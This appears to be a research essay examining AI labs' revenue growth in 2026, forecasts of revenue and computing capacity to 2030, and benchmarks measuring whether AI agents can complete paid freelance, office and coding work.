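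That percentage could be too low as a measure of software work, because companies that make other coding tools buy Claude by the token, and their payments don't count as Claude Code revenue. It could also be too high, because some customers use Claude Code to write documents and analyse data.

Observers mostly agree that coding drove the growth. CNBC, as reported by the Milwaukee Sun, attributes Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 largely to Claude Code. Blake lists coding agents first among the reasons for OpenAI's business growth, ahead of ChatGPT Work, a product for general office tasks. You and Bye note that growth accelerated at about the time coding agents became reliable. But none of them gives the percentage of growth that came from coding, and timing alone isn't enough to separate coding's effect from that of other uses the same new models made possible.

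AI companies do some business outside software. Deloitte, the consulting firm, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, although that figure doesn't show how many use it. Law firms also appear to be worth competing for. After Anthropic launched its own legal product, Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI. But Sacra still describes finance, law, marketing and operations mainly as areas where Anthropic could expand, and notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed any significant revenue from scientific research.

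On this evidence, software probably accounts for a far larger share of the labs' revenue than of the world's knowledge work. If so, we can learn a lot about programming from the revenue growth since late 2025, but much less about accounting or law.

### A few thousand large accounts

More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier. These customers accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of about $230, close to the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month.

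Spending is very uneven even among the large accounts. Rolfes counted more than 1,000 customers spending over $1 million a year in April, but five customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. No single customer provided more than 10%.

Anthropic's dependence on those five customers is shrinking. They provided 21% of its revenue in the third quarter, so their share in the first half must have been around 29%. They were still paying at a rate of about $14 billion a year, more than the two labs' combined run rate at the start of 2025.

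A few buyers can represent many users, because a firm that builds Claude into its own product counts as one customer however many people use the product. One of the five could be buying for a million programmers, or for people in a hundred different trades. Conversely, a large bank's spending may come mostly from a few teams of engineers.

### The slow summer and the October rebound

Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and its adjusted profit margin also dropped (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to about 4.6-fold a year, roughly the pace at which OpenAI and Anthropic together grew in 2025.

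The slowdown was sharper within the quarter, though. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September, or 9% in two months. At that pace it would have grown only 1.7-fold in a year. But in October alone it rose 14%, a pace that would make it nearly five times as large in a year.

Part of the jump may be due to Labor Day, which fell in the 28 days that ended on 30 September. Most American offices close that day, and losing one working day in 20 could lower usage fees by a few per cent. In any case, one month of strong growth is weak evidence of a lasting recovery.

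Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimates that contract discounts and lower prices on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives more weight to the quality of the models. He writes that users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, that the company's Fable model had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. If customers switch to new models that quickly, one disappointing release could plausibly hurt sales within weeks.

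OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. Its third-quarter revenue was $40 billion annualized, but its run rate at the end of September was $50 billion, so its sales must have climbed steeply in late summer, just as Anthropic's were slowing. Anthropic then added $10 billion to its run rate in October, while OpenAI's barely moved for two months, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI's end-of-November figure was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026), which implies an outlook of about $62 billion.

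Sacra notes that many firms use both suppliers and shift work to whichever has the better model for a particular task. Such a shift raises one lab's revenue and lowers the other's, but the amount of work that AI does may not change. The combined figure is therefore a better guide to that amount than either company's own.

Combined growth has slowed too. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and took around four months to double again. Since August it has grown at a pace of 2.4 to 2.9 times a year, as shown in the first table. That is slower than in 2024, when the total was a small fraction of its present size. Three months are too few to tell whether the slowdown is permanent or will last only until the next generation of models.

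### What it costs to supply the work

Revenue would be a poor guide to demand if the labs were selling far below cost, because some customers would leave once prices rose. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the change mainly to the high price of computing power bought on short contracts. It also recorded about $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, though these charges required no cash in the quarter. Excluding these charges and share-based pay, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue.

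The net loss looks much worse, at $23.3 billion for the quarter, but $21.9 billion of that is an accounting entry. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares, and the amount it had to record as owing on them rose with the company's value. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that the same kind of entry made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year. The business itself generated $6.6 billion of cash in nine months.

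Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, including spending for purposes other than serving customers. On the whole, then, its prices more than cover the cost of the computing its customers use. If AI work is cheap compared with human work, investor subsidies are not the main reason, at least at Anthropic.

OpenAI's position is weaker. TechnoEdge puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at about $10.9 billion, more than its revenue for the period. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company is far from profitability. Some of OpenAI's customers may pay less than their usage costs, but the operating loss doesn't prove that OpenAI loses money on each sale, because it also includes salaries and the cost of training future models.

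### What a sale reveals about the work

Anthropic charges developers by the token, whatever the tokens are used for. In September 2026, about 950 Claude agents in the company's own life-sciences laboratory searched biological datasets for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. The search helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still under investigation. At the price of Fable 5.1, the most expensive model on Sacra's list, a drug company would have paid at most about $10,500 for a run of that size. It would have paid the same for that many tokens if the agents had found nothing, or if they had been processing invoices that a clerk used to handle.

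This also means better models can do more work for less revenue. In August, Rolfes told Axios that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could be cheaper per successful task than lower-priced models, because customers repeat fewer queries and pay fewer people to check the results. If a new model succeeds on the first attempt where an older one needed three, the customer gets the same work done and may pay the lab less.

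The effect on workers can be unclear even when an improvement is well documented. PwC, another consulting firm, reportedly used Claude to shorten an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. The insurer may then have needed fewer underwriters, or the same underwriters may have handled more policies. Much of the ten weeks may also have been waiting time, in which case the change saved few hours of labour.

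The accounts offer some evidence that customers are doing more than experimenting. Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, after accounting for those who left. Total revenue grew about 13-fold over the same year, so if the retention figure covers all customers, roughly 70% of current revenue comes from customers Anthropic already had. Firms seldom increase their spending ninefold after a failed trial, so most of this money probably pays for something customers find useful.

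Anthropic's customers have made few long-term commitments. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of future contracted revenue, about two months of sales at October's pace. Rolfes described its revenue as repeatable "but not necessarily contractual", and Axios reported in June that resistance to the cost of AI could become a serious problem for the company. A firm that had dismissed the people who used to do the work would find it hard to stop paying, whatever its contract allowed, while one that had only given its staff a faster tool could go back to the old way within a week. Both kinds of customer look the same in Anthropic's revenue until one tries to cancel.

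## Projections of revenue to 2030

OpenAI and Anthropic could lose some of those customers and still meet the revenue half of Patel's forecast. From the autumn run rate of $131 billion, growth of 11% a year would take them past $200 billion by the end of 2030. Larger totals need faster growth, at a yearly rate of (target / starting revenue)^(1 / years) − 1:

| Combined run rate at the end of 2030 | Growth needed from $105 billion in August 2026 | Growth needed from $131 billion in October 2026 |
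|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 27% a year | 22% a year |
| $1 trillion | 68% a year | 63% a year |
| $10 trillion | 186% a year | 183% a year |

Mature technology companies have recently grown their revenue by 20 to 30% a year. Even at that rate, the labs' revenue would reach about $300 billion by 2030. To reach $10 trillion, it would have to nearly triple every year.

Growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, so a constant rate is a poor model. If growth slows along the path You and Bye describe, from a tripling down to 25% a year, $105 billion becomes $315 billion in August 2027, $630 billion in 2028, $945 billion in 2029 and about $1.2 trillion in August 2030. Much depends on the first year. If the labs' revenue only doubles in that year and then grows by 50%, 25% and 25%, it reaches about $490 billion in 2030. Since August it has grown at a pace between doubling and tripling each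 year.

You and Bye also calculated that if the labs' revenue keeps tripling every year, it will grow about tenfold every two years and equal today's whole world economy in roughly six. They call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast, but it implies that within six years either the labs' growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the entire economy.

### What the labs and their bankers expect

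OpenAI doubled its revenue forecast for 2030 in little more than a year. In 2025 it told potential investors to expect $174 billion (Calcalist, *OpenAI eyes $13B in revenue this year, $174B by 2030*). By February 2026 the forecast was above $280 billion (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). A presentation from last summer put the figure at $350 billion, according to a Chinese summary of the Financial Times' reporting (鲍, 2026, *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*).

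OpenAI now expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). If it hits the 2027 figure, it would then need to grow 49% a year to reach $350 billion in 2030. So either OpenAI expects its growth to slow sharply after 2027, or its 2030 figure is out of date.

Much of the first increase may have come from advertising. OpenAI told investors it would earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). The plan assumes 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, or about $36 a year from each. The Information reports slightly different figures, with $102 billion from ads out of a total of $284 billion. Without ads, the total is $182 billion, only slightly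 more than the 2025 forecast of $174 billion. The earlier forecast may also have included some advertising, since OpenAI was already considering ads and expected much of its growth to come from agents and unlaunched products.

This money belongs in N, the revenue that doesn't replace labour, so OpenAI could earn every dollar of it without automating anyone's job.

Goldman Sachs expects much more revenue from Anthropic in 2030 than OpenAI expects for itself. *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bank's analysts project about $685 billion, including $586 billion from businesses. Anthropic's internal forecasts reportedly went only as far as 2028, when they put revenue at $190 to $200 billion. Goldman was helping to sell Anthropic's shares at the time, which gave it a reason to project high revenue. *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic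 revenue above $600B by 2030* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces a post on X that lists Goldman's projections as $52 billion for 2026, $136 billion for 2027 and $442 billion for 2029. If the post is accurate, Goldman assumes that growth slows every year, from 2.6-fold in 2027 to about 1.5-fold in 2030.

Goldman's forecast of Anthropic's revenue and OpenAI's forecast of its own add up to just over $1 trillion, close to the result of the projection above in which growth slows. The sum could be too high, because both forecasts may depend on winning the same customers.

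The share price reflects investors' own expectations. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) estimated how much revenue Anthropic would need in 2031 to justify a value of $2 trillion. They assumed that shareholders want a return of 10% a year, which gives a market value for 2031. They divided that value by 21.3, the usual ratio of price to expected earnings among large technology companies, to get expected profit, and assumed that profit would be 23.7% of revenue. Their estimate was $519 billion, although the steps they describe give closer to $640 billion. Anthropic now trades at about $1.4 trillion, according to Dina, so the same method implies roughly $360 to $450 billion.

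Bernstein and Cummings think such revenue is unrealistic and that AI shares look like a bubble. They may be right, but a burst bubble would not necessarily prove Patel wrong. In their example of a bad outcome, investors lose $1 trillion, but Anthropic's revenue still reaches $251 billion in 2031.

The boldest forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he found it hard to see how there wouldn't be "trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030", apparently meaning for the industry as a whole. His forecast starts from what AI will be able to do. He guessed that within one to two years labs might have a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many copies of a model as capable as a Nobel laureate. Firms would then need another year or two to put it to use. In the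 slowest case he found plausible, labs reach that capability in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030.

Apart from the geniuses, Amodei's slow case looks much like Patel's forecast. Both expect AI that falls short of a skilled person to bring in hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but they disagree about how soon better AI will arrive.

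Amodei would not risk his company on the faster projections. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would rise from about $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $100 billion by the end of the year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two ahead. If it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. With two months of the year left, the run rate was $81 billion, so growth had slowed very little.

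The simplest way to project revenue is to extend the trend. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, examines arguments that AI's growth will stall and finds most of them unconvincing. It concludes that if revenue keeps growing as it has, it could pay for the training clusters of 2030, which would cost more than $100 billion. It concedes that hundreds of billions in revenue might seem extreme, but argues that AI could be worth trillions if it made people more productive at a large fraction of work tasks.

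If the two labs' revenue had kept tripling every year from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, it would have reached about $40 billion by August 2026 and $4.7 trillion by the end of 2030. Their actual revenue in August 2026 was more than two and a half times that $40 billion.

### How many more markets will open

Sales of a new product often follow an S-curve. They start slowly, rise steeply as the product catches on, and level off once most people who want it have it. An industry can keep growing for much longer if a new curve starts before the last one flattens. According to You and Bye, growth in general is often "a series of stacked S-curves".

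New products have already sped up OpenAI's revenue growth once. Its revenue was $28 million in 2022, mostly from GPT-3, a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its run rate to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents started the next period of rapid growth in late 2025.

Suppose a new market opens every 18 months and each is four times as big as the one before. Total revenue then grows about 2.5-fold a year for as long as new markets keep opening, even though revenue from each one eventually levels off. If coding agents turn out to be the last big market for a while, total revenue levels off once the programmers and firms that want them have them. Revenue is nearly the same in both cases while coding revenue is still rising steeply, so we can't tell from growth in 2026 which case we are in.

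You and Bye suggest two thresholds that might come next: agents that can carry out large projects, and agents that can do most office work besides coding. The second would open an enormous market. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its potential market exceeded $30 trillion, which is about the whole wage bill for knowledge work. But a lab can win most of that market only with AI that does most of the work, so the market's size is not evidence that revenue will reach that level.

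Revenue could grow a great deal as more people and companies adopt AI, even if models cross no new capability threshold. You and Bye think that if the two labs pass $300 billion in revenue by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving at that point. More revenue also lets the labs buy more computing power, which they use to build better models and earn more revenue.

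One argument for slower growth is that the market for AI coding tools could saturate. Coding is the part of knowledge work where AI sells best, but the number of programmers and the money available for software are limited. Traditional software companies tend to level off one or two years after they find a product that customers want, according to Exponential View. OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken that pattern, so it is a weaker guide to their growth than to an ordinary company's.

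Competition could slow revenue growth even if demand keeps growing. 鲍 reports that OpenAI has cut its prices heavily to win business customers from Anthropic and to hold off cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said that someone who rents a rack of Nvidia chips and runs Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, can earn more than the rack costs. The labs can therefore charge a large premium only for work that open models can't yet do.

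Dylan Patel also thinks safety rules could hold revenue down. If the labs keep their best models to themselves, rivals catch up with the models on sale, and customers have less reason to pay extra.

Saturation would slow automation along with revenue, but a price war would probably speed automation up.

### Contracts and chips

Anthropic has signed contracts that make sense only if it keeps growing. It has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $71 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due by 2045. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

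Anthropic's contracts to 2030 total $451.6 billion, or about $106 billion a year. If its revenue stays at 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, as in the third quarter, those contracts correspond to average revenue of roughly $180 billion a year, more than twice the October run rate. Goldman's forecast for 2030 has almost the same ratio, with $685 billion of revenue and nearly $400 billion of computing costs. Those costs for a single year are almost as much as Anthropic has committed to pay over the whole period, so it has yet to order most of the computing power that Goldman's forecast requires.

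OpenAI depends more on investors. It expects to take in about $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030 but to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure alone, according to 鲍. Dina reports that OpenAI has struggled to close a reduced funding round of $20 billion and has given investors more time. If investors hold back, OpenAI will have to buy less computing power and will have less to sell.

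In September 2025, the consulting firm Bain estimated that the AI industry would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power needed to meet demand, and would probably fall $800 billion short (Bloomberg, *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says*, 2025). Even with that shortfall, the estimate implies revenue of $1.2 trillion, far more than Patel predicted a few months later.

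Chip production limits how much computing AI labs can add, however much money they have. The industry measures data centres by the electric power they draw, in gigawatts. Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic each started 2026 with about 2 gigawatts or less and should each end it with more than 5. They are taking about 30% of the new capacity in 2026 and may take 40 to 50% in 2027.

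He estimates that a lab uses about 40% of its computing power to serve customers and the rest for research and training. For Anthropic that would be about 2 gigawatts, so its $81 billion run rate comes to roughly $40 billion per gigawatt. Suppose that both labs earn this much on the capacity that serves customers, and that together they take 45% of the world's new capacity in 2027 and half of it afterwards:

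| End of year | The two labs' capacity | Capacity serving customers | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 gigawatts | 4 gigawatts | $160 billion |
| 2027 | 33 gigawatts | 13 gigawatts | $520 billion |
| 2028 | 68 gigawatts | 27 gigawatts | $1.1 trillion |
| 2029 | 115 gigawatts | 46 gigawatts | $1.8 trillion |

On these assumptions, there are enough chips for the slowing path to $1.2 trillion, but reaching $10 trillion by the end of 2030 would require revenue per gigawatt to rise to nearly four times today's level. That could happen, since newer chips do several times more work per watt and Dylan Patel thinks revenue per gigawatt might double by the end of 2027. But he also thinks the labs will shift computing power from customers to research, which would lower the totals in the table.

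Amodei's projection of trillions in revenue assumes a much faster expansion. He estimated that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and assumed that this amount would triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. Dylan Patel's figure for 2029 is a third of that. Chipmakers depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which depends on mirrors from Carl Zeiss, and Patel expects only about 100 of the most advanced machines for 2030. Suppliers that far from the final customer are slow to believe that demand will boom. Local politics may also slow construction, and Patel mentions restrictions on data centres in New York and Texas.

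Chips limit automation as well as revenue. In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel guessed in passing that one gigawatt could sustain roughly a million AI white-collar workers. If 95% of a $30 trillion wage bill goes to workers paid $100,000 a year each, it covers 285 million people, and AI would need 285 gigawatts to replace them. Dylan Patel's forecasts imply about 400 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2030. If 40% of that serves customers, it could run about 160 million AI workers, a little over half the number needed.

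The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If models needed a tenth of the computing power for the same work, the shortage would disappear, and the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by more than a factor of ten every year. But better models have also tended to use more tokens per task, and an agent that works all day on a hard problem may need far more computing power than the guess allows.

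If the guess is about right, it also sets a minimum price for AI work. A gigawatt of computing costs $10 to $15 billion a year, so an AI worker would cost at least $10,000 to $15,000 a year, or 10 to 15% of the $100,000 salary. Automating 95% of knowledge work would then bring in nearly $3 trillion a year or more. The case in which AI does all the work for 1% of the human salary would require computing to be at least ten times as efficient.

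### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts of the labs' revenue over the past two years were too low. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

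Sceptics of the labs' plans also did badly. In April 2025, *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025) called OpenAI's forecast for 2029 "fantasy" because revenue would have to double every year from less than $4 billion in 2024. At that pace OpenAI would have earned about $16 billion in 2026, but it now expects $35 billion. Even *AI 2027*, which most readers took as an extreme scenario, seems to have set revenue too low. Someone who appears to have worked on it wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that lab revenue was ahead of its predictions.

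Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which the median forecast was fairly close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%, although on one test of hacking skill the median was 20 points too low. Revenue in 2026 may have surprised people because they didn't foresee how much customers would pay once coding agents became reliable.

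OpenAI's record of forecasting its finances is mixed. It forecast revenue of $13 billion for 2025 and earned about that much. In October 2026 it expected to end the year at a run rate of $70 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026), but at the end of November its run rate was still about $50 billion. It is also burning about 80% more cash this year than it had forecast. In February, the investor Jim Chanos suggested that its long-range projections were perhaps "just guesses", a remark The Information thought others would sympathize with.

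Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18. Applying this to a forecast that covers years is a stretch, but if Amodei's horizon is too short by the same factor, revenue will reach the trillions between 2030 and 2037.

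## Tests of whether AI can complete paid work

Even an accurate revenue forecast doesn't show whether AI can complete a piece of work without human help. Several research groups and companies now test this by giving models work that professionals were paid to do, or tasks closely modelled on it. In the test closest to ordinary paid work, the best model now completes about 40% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best model in October 2025.

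### Freelance projects

The test in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. In one, a client renovating a bathroom supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wants a clean plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the new room. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

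The projects include 3D product models, animated advertisements, video games, audio editing and data analysis. Programming and writing make up a smaller share of the index than of most AI tests. The index therefore complements the labs' revenue, which is probably better evidence about programming than about other work.

An agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three people then compare its work with what the professional delivered. Each judges whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. There is no partial credit. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. A score of 100% would be better than ordinary human performance, because the test includes only successful human work and freelancers sometimes disappoint their clients.

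At launch the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliveries, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, and some deliveries had more than one fault. One agent made an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, and in another project a house looked different from one picture to the next. The agents did best at sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

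The record has risen quickly since then:

| Date | Best model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which puts Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each. Only one model reaches the highest rate, and the next best score about half that.

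Some of the rise is due to the agents having more resources. At launch each could spend up to $30 on a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise their work. An employer could provide all of this too, so the higher scores are real, but they overstate how much the models themselves improved.

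Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects because American export controls interrupted the test. It would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the rest, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Human judging is slow and expensive, and the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead. The AI judge agreed with human judges about older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. The bathroom project shows how such a mistake can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, and a client in a hurry might not open it.

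### Office tasks graded against experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more professions, with 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge which is better or call it a tie.

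In the first results, from autumn 2025, the best model won or tied just under half the time, and scores had been rising roughly linearly. By December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%.

In the same autumn, AI came close to matching experts on GDPval but failed almost every freelance project in the other test. The main reason is probably that the tests differ in the size and kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as kinds of work common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. A freelance project in their index can require several programs and a dozen files that have to agree with one another. The researchers take GDPval's results as a sign that AI can help people a great deal, but consider it a poor measure of whether AI can complete a whole project.

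A high win rate also doesn't mean the work is usable. If experts prefer the model's report in seven cases out of ten, the other three may be slightly worse or may contain an error that would lose the firm a client.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) objects to choosing tasks by their share of GDP. It argues that many tasks don't justify the price of the best models, so a test of those models should concentrate on the fields where they will matter most. Its own test has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for a buyer deciding which model to pay for. GDPval's broader selection is better suited to assessing Patel's forecast, which is about all knowledge work, so a land registry clerk counts as much towards it as a chip designer.

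### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programming tests used to check only whether code worked. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a higher standard, made for the coding company Cognition. It measures whether an open-source project's maintainer, who decides which changes go into the program, would accept the AI's change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They listed what they would look for in a review, including good tests, consistent style and no unnecessary changes, and marked which criteria a change had to meet to be accepted.

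Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and left more for the agent to work out. For example, the instructions may mention a bug in one part of a program when a careful programmer would also find and fix the same bug in a similar part. Scores fell sharply for some models. Kimi K3 went from 44.2% on the previous version to 17.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. In November Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

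The share of Fable 5.2's changes that a maintainer would accept is higher than its average score of 49.1%. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, while one that clears them all earns up to 100%, depending on the criteria it meets. At least 49.1% of the changes must therefore have cleared every blocker. If those changes earned 80% of the points on average, the share was about 61%.

The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition's checks often found cases that the original changes had overlooked. In one instance, an agent found a security hole. Some human-written code that maintainers merged would presumably fail this test.

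### How long a task AI can finish

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, states a model's ability as a length of time. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and averages the times of those who succeed. (The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very slow people.) It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. In simple form the curve is

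p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h / 4^(1/b).

Suppose a model's 50% horizon is ten hours. If b is 1, its 80% horizon is two and a half hours. If b is 0.5, so that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is only about 38 minutes. The ten hours are the time a person would need for the task, which the model might finish in a few minutes.

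A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to half. It was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Horizons doubled about every seven months over that period. In February 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval is this wide because METR still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, even after enlarging its collection in January. The horizon therefore lies beyond most of the data, and one or two tasks can move the estimate by hours.

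*METR Time Horizons*, a post whose title puts current growth at tenfold a year, reports that the 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together, but that the 50% horizon has recently grown much faster. A reader suggested that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures, and some of METR's own staff apparently suspect the same. The 80% horizon is probably the better guide for now, because there are more tasks near that length to measure and because it is closer to what an employer needs. Many forecasts of automation still start from the 50% figures.

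It is also doubtful that horizons apply outside software, so a model with a 14-hour horizon for programming may have no meaningful horizon for an architect's work. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate horizons for the freelance projects and couldn't, because models did just as well on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

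### Errors that add up, and errors that get fixed

People who doubt that AI will soon do long jobs often point to simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent prepares a company's tax return in 20 steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, the whole return is correct with probability

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

An accountant with that record would lose her job. To get 90% of returns right, the agent would have to succeed at about 99.5% of the steps.

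This calculation assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. If it catches and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, its chance of a correct return becomes (0.95 + 0.05r)^20:

| Share of errors repaired | Steps right in the end | Correct returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.5% | 60% |
| 80% | 99% | 82% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 90% |

An agent that learned to check its work could go from useless to fairly good without getting better at the individual steps. Something like this may have happened on the freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues observed that many failures in 2025 happened because agents couldn't check and fix their work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. According to the Center for AI Safety, the agents of 2026 still overrated their own work, but the results improved when the second agent examined it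 as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

Assuming that errors are independent also makes the problem look worse than it is. Suppose the agent gets every step right on the simpler half of the returns and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 95% per step, but it now completes about 56% of returns correctly. The flat success rates on the freelance projects fit this uneven pattern better than they fit independent errors. If each hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, long projects would fail far more often than short ones.

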